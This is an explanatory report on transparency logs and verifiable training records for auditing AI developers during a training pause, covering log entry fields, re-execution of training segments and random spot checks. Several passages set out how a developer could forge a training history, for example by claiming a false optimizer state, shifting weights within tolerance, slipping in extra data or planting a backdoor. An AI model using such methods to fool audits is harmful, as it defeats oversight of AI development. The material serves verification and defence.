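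A log's operator can recover from some failures if someone else has a copy of the log. In March 2022 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, found entries with wrong timestamps in its Oak 2022 log. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022) describes how its engineers compared 3,483 suspicious entries with a copy that Google kept, identified 370 as corrupted, and retrieved the correct data from Google.

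A flipped bit would do less harm to a checkpoint log than it did to Yeti. Every other entry's inclusion proof would still match the signed root, so only the developer with the damaged entry would lose its evidence. But that developer might not find out until June, when it would be too late to log the file again. Each developer should therefore check its inclusion proof as soon as its entry appears, and send every hash to at least two logs run by different operators.

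### Tile-based logs

Since 2025 the web has been moving to a simpler kind of log. Aas (2025) explains in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's old logs cost nearly seven figures a year in cloud services. Each log covered six months and took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database that had to calculate a separate answer to every request. Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database.

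The new logs store the tree in small files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or entries. A full tile never changes, so the operator can put it on an ordinary web server and anyone can copy it. The operator also waits until an entry has a place in the tree before replying to whoever submitted it. This makes submissions slightly slower, but it removes the merge delay, which several important logs had exceeded. *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* (McPherrin, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Let's Encrypt's tile-based logs, Sycamore and Willow, were ready for use and that its old logs would stop taking entries that week.

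Tiles don't protect against software bugs. The Swiss network operator IPng retired a tile-based log in September 2025 after a bug put wrong data in two of its entries. Chrome had anticipated such problems and required every certificate to have at least one promise from an old-style log. By November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) was consulting the industry in *Discussion* about dropping that rule.

This design suits checkpoints well, partly because a checkpoint log would be tiny. A million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 megabytes, so every interested university, newspaper and government could keep a complete copy.

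Certificate logs, however, are a poor model for how long to keep entries. Certificates expire, so operators split their logs by expiry date and shut down the old parts. McPherrin announced the closure of Let's Encrypt's old-style logs for 2025 in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (January 2026). A dispute about a model, by contrast, might arise five years after the developer logged it. Google keeps copies of many old certificate logs, but Valsorda doubts that it can do so forever and built a prototype for storing them at the Internet Archive (*Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, 2025). The parties to a pause should arrange a similar archive at the start.

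### Who would run a checkpoint log?

Certificate authorities, browser makers and companies such as Cloudflare run the web's certificate logs. A checkpoint log could also have an independent operator, but it would need to restrict who can write to it. Certificate logs accept only certificates from recognised authorities, because otherwise anyone could flood them with junk. A hash doesn't show whether it came from a genuine checkpoint, so a checkpoint log would have to accept entries only from registered developers.

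The developer could also run the log itself. Valsorda says that in newer transparency logs, whoever makes the entries normally also operates the log, and users rely on inclusion proofs and stronger protection against split views instead of an operator's promises. There is also a precedent for outside audits of a company's own log. WhatsApp runs a log of its users' encryption keys and worked with Cloudflare on an auditor.

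If the developer runs the log, trust in it depends mostly on the witnesses. Rival developers would be good witnesses because they have a strong motive to catch each other cheating. A witness needs to do little more than store one tree head and check a short proof, and it never sees or needs the checkpoints. But rivals also have a motive to withhold their signatures just before a deadline, so that a competitor's model appears to have missed it. Adding universities, auditors and government bodies as witnesses would help, provided that no group is large enough to block the log or approve two versions of it.

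### Who would look for false entries?

Witnesses check only that a log is append-only, not what its entries mean. As Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs", so someone has to read and judge the entries.

Who can check a log's entries varies from log to log. The Go programming language has a log that records a hash for each version of each software package, and anyone can check that no version has two different hashes. The makers of the USB Armory, a small security device, log both its source code and its finished firmware, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare. In a log of website certificates, only a site's owner knows whether they requested a given certificate.

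Checkpoint entries are harder to check than any of these, because only someone with the checkpoint file can tell whether an entry is false, and usually only the developer who made the file has it.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) applies certificate transparency to AI models that anyone can download. It proposes that publishers sign their models and record the signatures in a public log, where they can watch for signatures they didn't make. This works because publishers are harmed if somebody distributes a tampered model under their name, so they have a reason to check. In a pause, the publisher is the suspect. Its rivals and the public have a reason to look for false entries, but they don't have the model files to check the entries against.

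Until the operator reveals the checkpoint behind a hash, outsiders can only count entries, notice gaps in a regular schedule, and spot the same hash appearing twice.

Verifiers also need the whole log, not just a search page. An ordinary log can prove that an entry is present, but not that a search has returned every match. To show that no entry before 1 March matches the released model, a verifier must check all of them, which takes seconds with a complete copy.

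Even a well-equipped watcher can miss unauthorized certificates in a public log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission, apparently as tests. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells a service that warns customers about such certificates. But its software didn't raise alerts for IP addresses, its filters were too crude for the volume of certificates it handles, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains. Cloudflare learned of the certificates in September 2025 from other people's reports.

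### What could penalise a missing entry?

Browsers enforce certificate transparency automatically, without anyone having to investigate or accuse a certificate authority. Chrome refuses a certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two different operators. Some customers of the certificate authority IdenTrust got error messages and had to replace their certificates because IdenTrust had used a log that browsers did not yet fully accept.

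Browser makers also monitor the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that continually checks whether logs are available, include what they should and remain consistent, and engineers who aim to respond to problems within a day. No organisation does this for AI checkpoints.

Logging depends on goodwill when no browser is involved. Most programs that look up internet addresses don't require certificates to be in a log, so Cloudflare considers itself lucky that Fina logged the twelve certificates. A voluntary checkpoint log would also depend on goodwill.

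The nearest equivalent to a browser might be a cloud company that refuses to run a model without inclusion proofs from two logs. The company would only have to hash the weights and check two short proofs. This would cover models that developers run on other companies' computers, but many developers have their own data centres. More fundamentally, a certificate is worthless until a browser accepts it, whereas a developer can continue training from a checkpoint, or use it internally to write code and do research, even if nobody else ever sees it.

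The parties to a pause therefore have to create penalties themselves. One is to treat any model with no log entry by 1 March as made after that date. A developer that doesn't log a model faces no consequence until it releases the model or otherwise needs to prove the model's age, so this penalty does little to deter secret work.

The agreement could also require entries on a schedule, such as every Monday. Anyone could then see that an entry is missing without opening any files, and the agreement can specify what follows, such as an inspection within a week. After several missed entries, it might release the other developers from their own promises to pause. This would give the developer a reason to keep logging even if no government enforced the agreement. But logs go offline and databases lose entries, so the agreement should require a penalty only if the entry is missing from every log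 the developer uses, and should allow a day or two to resubmit it.

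## What should each log entry contain, and what do AI developers log today?

A weekly log entry is of little use if it omits something the verifier later needs. A hash of the weights is enough to date a finished model, as in the dispute over 1 March. But a verifier that wants to re-execute a segment of training needs everything that went into it, and must know that the developer committed to all of it at the time.

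If the developer saves a checkpoint every thousand steps and writes an entry for each one, a usable entry would have eight fields.

| Field | What it fixes | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, with a running number | Which run the checkpoint belongs to, and its place there | Whether the developer is holding back other entries from the same run |
| Merkle root of the weights | The model | Whether a given file is the one the developer had |
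| Merkle root of the optimizer state | The running averages that carry over into the next step | Whether the next segment follows from this checkpoint |
| Merkle root of the data, in order | The contents of every batch in the segment | Whether the developer trained on the data it lists |
| Hash of the code and settings | The training method | Whether the developer changed the method afterwards to fit the result |
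| Random seed | The shuffling of the data and other random choices | Whether the same inputs lead to the same result |
| Hash of the previous entry | The checkpoint from which the segment started | Whether the segments join up into one run |
| Signature | Who made the entry | Whether the developer made it or somebody else did |

The developer can keep the completed entry private and publish only its hash and the signature. The entry doesn't need a date, since verifiers date it from the tree heads that outsiders saved.

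### Getting the fields right

The optimizer state is easy to overlook, but leaving it out gives a forger a lot of freedom. Many training methods adjust each weight using a running total of recent gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with that weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its running total is 1.0, and the next batch gives a gradient of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a simple method computes a new total of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.1 and a new weight of 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.39.

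A verifier that doesn't know the old total and assumes it was zero gets 0.48, so an honest record fails the check. A dishonest developer that wants the weight to end at 0.70 can claim in June that the old total was about −2.44, and the calculation will then give 0.70. It can choose a false total in this way for every weight in the model. Over a thousand steps it has less control, because later batches also move the weights, but it can still shift them however it likes at the start.

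The recording system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes a signed record for every training step, with commitments to the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The verifier checks that each record starts from the state in which the previous one ended. Liu and Sharma list swapping the optimizer state as one of three possible ways to get a false update past the system. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and in their main test on the largest model, training took at most 19% longer.

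A hash of the code commits the developer to a program but doesn't show that the program really trains the model. The program could contain a copy of the weights the developer wants and output them at the end of the segment, and re-execution would still match. Liu and Sharma block this by limiting the program's length, so that anything substantial the model learns has to come from the data. The settings should also list the software versions and the type of chip, because the same code can produce slightly different numbers on different systems.

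The developer should commit to the settings before the run begins. *OVIG* (2026) describes a design for auditing training through a blockchain, in which the trainer fixes the optimizer, batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule in advance. The auditors can then reconstruct the order of the batches themselves. They use random numbers only to choose which stretches of a finished run to open, so the audit doesn't affect the training. If a randomness beacon supplies the seed, the entry should name the beacon and the round so anyone can look up the value.

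The previous entry's hash shows which checkpoint a segment started from. The log's order doesn't show this when a developer has several runs under way, because their entries are mixed together. With the hashes, a verifier can trace a released model back, entry by entry, to the random weights at the start of its run. Tracing the run forwards requires the run identifier and running number, because an entry has no link to its successors. If a developer opens entries 1 to 40 of run 7 and a verifier later finds entry 43, the developer has to explain what happened to entries 41 to 43.

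Without its signature on each entry, the developer could disown an awkward one by claiming that the log's operator had inserted it. Liu and Sharma use each signing key only once and derive the next key from it with a hash function. Someone who steals a key can therefore sign later records but can't derive earlier keys.

### A chained record and its limits

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* gives a simple example of a chained record, which it calls a proof of training ledger. The aim is to pay suppliers of training data according to how much their data improved a model. The developer builds the ledger in three stages.

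1. Before training, it computes a Merkle root over the identifiers of all the training documents, and a salted commitment C₀ to the starting weights.
2. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it writes an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's evaluation scores and a commitment to the new weights.
3. It links the entries by setting h₀ = C₀ and then hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

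The ledger's final fingerprint consists of the data root, the commitments to the first and last weights, the number of entries and the last link in the chain. An auditor recomputes the data root from the identifiers, replays the chain, compares the first and last commitments with the actual models, and checks that the reported scores match the entries.

According to the paper, these checks "do not independently verify that the underlying training or valuation computation" was correct. A developer could fill the ledger with invented weights, chain the entries properly and still pass all four checks.

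The developer could also rebuild the whole chain later, as with Berghoff's signed tree, unless it had published the last link at the time. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* suggests publishing that link on a blockchain but leaves this for future work.

The ledger's entries also omit the optimizer state, code and seed, which a large model would need. The data root covers document identifiers, so if these are ordinary names, the developer could change a document's text without changing the root. The paper's experiments used a small classifier trained on a dozen examples per subject, and they tested the pricing method, not the ledger.

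Evaluation scores are worth including in each log entry. A developer that commits to each checkpoint's scores as it goes can't later revise its account of when the model became capable. It could still log false scores, but a trusted checker with access to the checkpoint can repeat the tests.

### Why an honest copy may not match

A developer can have the right model and still fail to reproduce its hash. *ML Model Signing* (Maruseac, 2024) points out that a model is a directory of separate files, often totaling hundreds of gigabytes or more, in formats that only machine learning uses. If the developer renames a file, converts it to another format or splits the weights into a different number of files, the hash changes even though the model behaves the same.

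An entry should state the hash function, the chunk size and the order of the pieces, because the same model files can produce different hashes depending on these choices. The signing software that Meiklejohn and colleagues built goes through a model's files in alphabetical order. To save time, it can split large files into chunks (one gigabyte by default), hash each chunk, and then hash the list of results. The result differs from hashing the whole file at once, and it also changes with the chunk size. It is safer still to hash each block of weights under its name in the model, in a fixed number format, so that the result doesn't depend on how the developer stored the files.

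*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds the weights to eight decimal places before hashing to absorb small numerical differences, but nearly equal values can still round differently. If one computer gets 0.124999 and another gets 0.125001, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13, and the hashes differ completely. With billions of weights, some will always fall on a boundary like this. So a verifier that re-executes a segment still has to accept a near match, and can use the logged hash only to confirm that the developer's file is the original.

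Damage to the file is another risk. Suppose a disk error flips one bit in a two-terabyte checkpoint. If the developer hashed the whole checkpoint as a single file, the hashes will differ, and the verifier can't tell a flipped bit from a different model. If the developer used a Merkle tree with a leaf for every megabyte, the verifier will find that all but one of the roughly two million leaves match.

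Keeping a second copy of the checkpoint is the simpler safeguard, but the developer can also repair the damage by flipping each bit in turn until the hash matches, as Ayer did to diagnose the broken certificate log. A one-megabyte leaf has 8 million bits, so this takes about two hours on a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second. A one-gigabyte leaf would take about 250 years on the same computer.

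### Keeping the files

If a developer deletes a checkpoint, the log entry proves only that the developer once logged 32 bytes. To re-execute part of a run, a verifier needs the whole training transcript, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the developer hand it over inside a data centre that both sides trust. The developer therefore has to keep the data, code and optimizer states along with the weights, and storing them costs much more than the log itself.

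Developers don't generally promise to keep the checkpoints from a training run. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that doesn't cover the thousands of checkpoints saved during training.

An agreement could treat an entry that the developer can't open as a violation. Disks do fail, though, so it would be better to discover losses early, and a verifier could ask for spot checks inside the trusted data centre. If the developer has lost 1 percent of a checkpoint's leaves and the verifier requests 300 at random, the chance of missing the loss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Cryptographers have also designed "proofs of retrievability", which let the holder of a file show that it still has the file without sending it.

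### What the log gives away

Hashes keep the model secret, but competitors can still learn about its training from when entries appear. If a developer publishes an entry for every checkpoint and labels it with its run, a competitor can see how many runs are under way, when each began and how long it lasted. A gap of four days suggests a hardware failure. Two entries with the same predecessor suggest that training went wrong and the developer went back to an earlier checkpoint. When the longest run ends, the competitor can start guessing the launch date.

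A signature on a log entry can reveal which engineer is working on which run. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording people's contributions to the governance of AI systems, warns that signatures create privacy and coercion risks. It therefore allows people to sign under pseudonyms or have a steward sign for them. A developer can similarly avoid identifying its engineers by signing with a company key.

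Run identifiers, step numbers and settings are easy to guess, so each field needs its own salt to keep it hidden. The developer can arrange the salted fields in a small Merkle tree and publish only the root. It can then reveal the run identifier to a verifier without revealing the learning rate. Data hashes need particular care. Liu and Sharma's records include a hash of every short passage in the training data, so that anyone can test whether a given text was there. They built their system partly for a public leaderboard of research models, where this is useful, but a company with secret data or facing copyright claims would probably not want to allow such tests.

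Batching hides the number of entries, which salting leaves visible. The developer keeps a detailed log in-house, combines the day's entries from all its runs in a Merkle tree, and publishes one root. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses this arrangement for training logs in general. The public part stays the same size however much the private log grows. However, the public log dates each entry only to the day.

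When the developer opens an entry, the inclusion proof still leaks a little information about the size of that day's tree. For example, a proof with ten hashes shows that the tree had between 513 and 1,024 leaves. The developer can prevent this by padding every day's tree to the same size with dummy entries.

The timing of batches can still reveal when the developer is active, unless it publishes them on a fixed schedule even when it has nothing to log. Publishing one root an hour takes up only 280 kilobytes a year. On a day with nothing to log, the tree would contain only dummy entries. Each dummy should be the hash of the word "empty" and a salt, so that the developer can reveal the salt and prove the entry is a dummy. If dummies were just random numbers, a developer could pass off a real checkpoint's entry as a dummy when a checker asked about it.

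When developers publish on a fixed schedule and include dummy entries, the public can't tell from the log whether real entries have stopped during a pause. Someone has to open the entries to find out. The parties could give this job to a trusted checker, or they could agree to leave out dummy entries until the pause ends, since a developer that has stopped training has less to hide.

### Signing released models

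The closest existing practice is signing finished models. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has worked with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, to extend its tools to AI models. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain how the signing works.

1. The publisher's software creates a new signing key for this one occasion.
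2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity and typically expires after about ten minutes.
3. The software hashes the model and signs the hash.
4. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public append-only log, and gets back an inclusion proof.
5. The publisher puts the proof next to the model for users to check.

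The publisher never has to look after a long-term key. Earlier schemes that required this had little success. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, has a signing feature, but fewer than 2 percent of its models use it. The main repository for Python software dropped a similar feature, partly because hardly anyone used it and partly because users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

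| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 | 167 | 168 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Signing and contacting the log took about half a second regardless of the model's size, and hashing took nearly all the remaining time. The time jumps once a model no longer fits in memory, because the computer has to read it from disk. In a separate test, saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13. Even without any improvement, logging would add about a fifth to the time a developer spends saving a checkpoint of that size.

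Sigstore's entries date a file and identify its publisher. They contain no optimizer state, data order, seed or link to an earlier checkpoint, so they don't record how the model was trained. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lists signed datasets and a trustworthy record of the training process as future steps. Sigstore's default signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects is weak.

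Still, a developer could use Sigstore for checkpoints now, since the log receives only the hash and the model can stay private. The Sigstore project wants training software to sign a model automatically whenever it saves one. If developers used this feature throughout training and at the end, they would have a basic checkpoint log with almost no extra work. They would have to sign under a neutral identity and add salts, or competitors could see from the log who saved what and when.

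*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an earlier project that tried to link a model's weights to the process that produced them. AICert uses a security chip found on most server motherboards. The chip records hashes of the computer's software as it starts up, then ties the training code, the data and the resulting weights together in a certificate. AICert worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only on public data in Microsoft's cloud. No third party had audited it.

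### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a scheme for commercial models in August 2026. Companies publish safety assessments of their models, but users can't confirm that they are using the model the company tested. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) notes that "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today. Commercial operating systems, by comparison, normally come with a list of components and their hashes.

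Tang first proposes that every deployed version of a model carry a published hash as part of its name. Users could replay its answers if the company ran the model so that the same input always gave the same output. Next, the company would run its safety tests inside secure hardware that keeps a complete and unalterable record of them. Finally, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit in advance to when it will become public, such as when public models surpass it on every risk the company tracks. Once it was public, anyone could check the hash and repeat the tests.

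If companies put these hashes in a dated log, outsiders would know a date by which each deployed model existed. That would settle many disputes like the one over 1 March, but only for versions in use by then. A model finished in February and kept in-house until June would have no hash until June. The escrow may also be too slow for a pause, because public models could need years to catch up and the other parties would want an answer within weeks. A trusted checker could open the file for them much sooner. Tang's scheme doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints, since its purpose is to identify the model people are using.

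### Frontier developers

As of early December 2026, none of the companies that train the most capable models appears to publish hashes of its training checkpoints. Some open research projects release the checkpoints themselves. EleutherAI, for example, released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, and anyone can download and hash them. But these models are small, and their developers have little reason to hide anything about them.

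Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a related prototype, FlashProve, that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The overhead is still high, at 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

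A developer that logged a FlashProve commitment to a model could later prove to outsiders that the model gave a certain set of answers, without revealing its weights. The proof would show what the logged model could do, but not what data or how much computing power went into it.

Researchers have concentrated on deployed models partly because developers have their own reasons to want proof of which version of a model is running, including protection against insiders who tamper with the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes such proof as feasible and commercially useful. It lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

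Regulators are in the same position. Many rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcing these rules depends on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training is available.

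## Can a log expose a training record that was invented?

A developer could fill in every field of every log entry on time and still have made up the contents, because a log can establish a record's date but not whether the record is true.

Suppose an agreement forbids training on code for computer attacks. In February a developer trains on such code anyway, writes a false list containing only permitted data, and logs the hashes of the list and the weights. In June both files match their hashes because they are the same files that were hashed in February, even though training on the listed data would not have produced those weights. A developer might also record training it never did, to account for the time its chips spent on a secret model.

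Rerunning some of the training segments is the most direct way to find out whether a record was invented. The log helps by fixing the whole record before the developer knows which segments the verifier will choose.

### Re-executing a segment

Before re-executing a segment, the verifier confirms that the files it received match the hashes in the log. Afterwards, it has to measure how close its result is to the recorded one.

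Nguyen and colleagues measure the error as a share of the distance that the weights moved. Suppose a model has two weights, which start the segment at 0.50 and 0.20. The developer records final values of 0.560 and 0.280, and the verifier gets 0.561 and 0.279. The weights moved about 0.100 in the verifier's run, and the result is about 0.0014 from the recorded one, so the error is 1.4 percent. If the developer had skipped the segment and logged the starting checkpoint again as its end, the error would be 100 percent.

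Honest records contain small errors because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPU models split the work differently, and that memory delays also change the order. The researchers trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and still got different weights.

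These differences grow during training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models. The differences have little time to build up over a short segment, so the verifier can accept any error below a set tolerance.

Choosing the tolerance is hard. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier trains its own model, re-executes segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. For their image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5 to 84 percent across runs. At 84 percent, a segment can pass even if its recorded end is far from correct.

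Even a 5 percent tolerance leaves room for cheating. At the end of each of 1,000 segments, a developer could shift the weights by slightly less than 5 percent of the distance they move in a segment, always in the same direction. Every segment would pass, but the shifts could add up to almost as much movement as 50 segments of training, unless later training undoes them. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work showing that forgers can exploit hardware noise to fool checks that compare weights.

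### Getting an exact match

Verifiers would not need a tolerance if training gave exactly the same numbers every time. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across their three GPU types by computing at higher precision than the final weights need and then rounding. Two GPUs occasionally get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer records which way it rounded in the close cases and the verifier rounds the same way. They tested the method on models with 23 million and 117 million weights.

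In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any single step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or a Mac and get the same result, bit for bit. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware, which makes it somewhat slower. It also keeps the training data in the same order regardless of how many machines share the work. Gensyn, the company behind the model, published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and wants volunteers to check the run together, one step at a time.

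A verifier with the same chips and software as the developer needs less than this, because training only has to be repeatable on one type of machine. Developers already want repeatable training for their own purposes. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built it into its V4 models, partly to make faults easier to trace, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of performance as minimal. *DASH* (2026) reports, though, that the usual method can slow the attention calculation, a central part of language models, by up to 37.9 percent, and presents a schedule that makes the repeatable version up to 1.28 times faster.

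If training is repeatable, the verifier can rerun it, hash the result and compare that hash with the log. This requires the right hardware, which may be rare or very expensive. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a disputed segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, until the stretches between them are small enough for the verifier to check.

An honest developer would still fail some exact checks, because chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model with 405 billion weights would involve between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If the run had 10,000 segments, between 1 and 10 percent of them could contain one. The parties would need a rule for this, such as checking more segments after a mismatch. A careful cheat could try to pass off tampering as hardware faults.

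*TAO* (2025) instead keeps the tolerance but sets it separately for each kind of operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If the two sides disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check. Separate tolerances allow less deviation than one tolerance for a whole segment, and the developer can train at full speed.

### Tying the random seed to the data

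A record can be false even if every segment re-executes correctly. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) considers only forgers who want to use less computation than the original training did, but Choi and colleagues, like Shavit, allow for a developer that uses more. They describe two ways to forge a training history. The forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or it can design or reorder the training data so that each step moves the weights in the direction the forger wants.

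Their defence is to take away the developer's choice of seed. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, joins the hashes together with a short random number, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

Here the d's are the data items and r is the random number, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed s then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.

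Suppose a developer trains on a million documents, one of them forbidden, and later replaces that document with a harmless one in its records. The new dataset has a different hash, which gives a different seed and puts all million documents in a new order. The saved checkpoints no longer fit that order. To make them fit, the developer would have to find a false dataset whose hash produces the right starting weights and order, and Choi and colleagues know of no better method than guessing.

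The developer can still choose r, a 32-bit value that allows about four billion seeds for each dataset. Taking r from a randomness beacon would remove most of that freedom and also help to date the run.

The developer must have its data before training begins, or at least in large batches that it can hash one at a time. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the data during training through its own attempts at a task. That is a serious limitation because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their best models can do.

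### Can cheaper tests replace re-execution?

Re-executing training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a test that could cover every segment. They used the fact that a model briefly memorizes the text it was just trained on, and so predicts it better than similar text it was never trained on. This advantage then fades, so if a checkpoint really came from the segment in the record, the advantage for that segment's data should peak at that checkpoint.

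They tested this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. To imitate an invented record, they trained up to the fifth checkpoint and then made up the rest by moving the weights in a straight line towards a final model. Measured performance along the way looked normal, but the memorization peaks were missing, and a sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to see this. The test only requires running the model on the data, without any training. With that sample size, they put the computation for their new checks at 1.3 percent of that used in the original training run.

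The memorization test also exposed developers that skipped some of the data they claimed to have used. It can't expose extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more text to one segment, or 5 percent more data consisting of computer code, the test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and rerunning it confirmed the cheating.

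A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape all these checks. That may be all a developer needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to judge a run with even less computation, using statistics that the developer reports for each batch, such as the size of the gradients. They did 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small neural network. They left some runs unaltered, and in others they corrupted the gradients or the data labels, or invented part of the record.

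One statistical detector rated a run with corrupted labels as more suspicious than an honest run in at least 98 percent of comparisons for two of the three networks. For invented runs, no detector exceeded 56 percent, where chance would give 50. A check designed to find repeated statistics flagged nothing, because the forger's copies were not exact.

The memorization test would probably have done better here, since the verifier computes it from the weights rather than from the developer's figures. Neither team tested it on these fakes, and only re-execution caught them.

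### How many segments to check

Berghoff's formula for random checks also gives the number of segments that the verifier needs to pick. If the developer invented a share *s* of the record, each pick is genuine with probability 1 − *s*, so the developer passes *k* checks with probability

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

The true chance is slightly lower, because the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

If a tenth of the record is invented, the developer has a 5.2 percent chance (0.9²⁸) of passing 28 checks and a 4.7 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of passing 29. The verifier therefore needs 29 checks to catch the developer at least 95 percent of the time, and many more if a smaller share of the record is invented.

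| Share of the record invented | Checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 7 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. Twenty-nine checks repeat 0.3 percent of the training in a run with 10,000 segments but 29 percent in a run with 100, so the share repeated depends heavily on how often the developer commits.

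Nguyen and colleagues' experiments roughly agree with the formula. With ten checks and a tenth of the run invented, the formula predicts that about 35 percent of fakes will pass. For the image classifier, 22 of 45 did. In 21 of those cases, the verifier picked only genuine segments. In the other, it picked the segment in which the developer had stopped training, after 35 of 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 58 percent and the tolerance for that run was 65 percent. The formula assumes that an invented segment always fails, which isn't true when the tolerance is this loose.

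Checking one run this way took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first had to train its own model to set the tolerance. In total, this took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. That would be impractical for a frontier model, so the verifier would have to measure the noise another way, perhaps by running a few segments twice.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single bad segment, such as the one in Berghoff's poisoning attack. A verifier who checks 29 of a run's 10,000 segments has a 0.3 percent chance of picking the bad one, and would almost certainly miss it unless something else, such as an unusually large change in the weights, gave a reason to look there. The verifier should also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, since a developer could otherwise splice together records from two runs.

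### Why the choice of segments has to stay secret

The formula fails if the developer can find out which segments the verifier will pick, because it could then train those properly and invent the others. The verifier should therefore choose at random after the developer has committed to the entire run.

A public log and a randomness beacon make it simple to choose which segments of a training record to check. The developer logs a Merkle root that covers every segment. Once independent witnesses have signed a tree head that includes the root, the parties hash the root with the next beacon value and use the result to pick the segments. Neither side can influence the choice, and anyone can confirm it later.

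If the verifier waits until the run ends to pick which segments to check, the developer has to store every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues' design saves space by picking segments after each pass through the data, but they point out a flaw. If the verifier will make ten checks in total and the tenth comes after 18 of 25 passes, the developer knows that nobody will check the last seven, and can invent the records for those passes without being caught.

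Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the verifier decide separately whether to check each segment, with the same small probability every time, so that past choices reveal nothing about future ones. In a run of 1,000 segments, a 2.9 percent chance of checking each one would mean 29 checks on average, and a developer that invented 100 segments would have only about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection. They have not built this version. Their experiments also tested only one way of inventing a run and did not include records designed to survive re-execution.

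### Checking while the model trains

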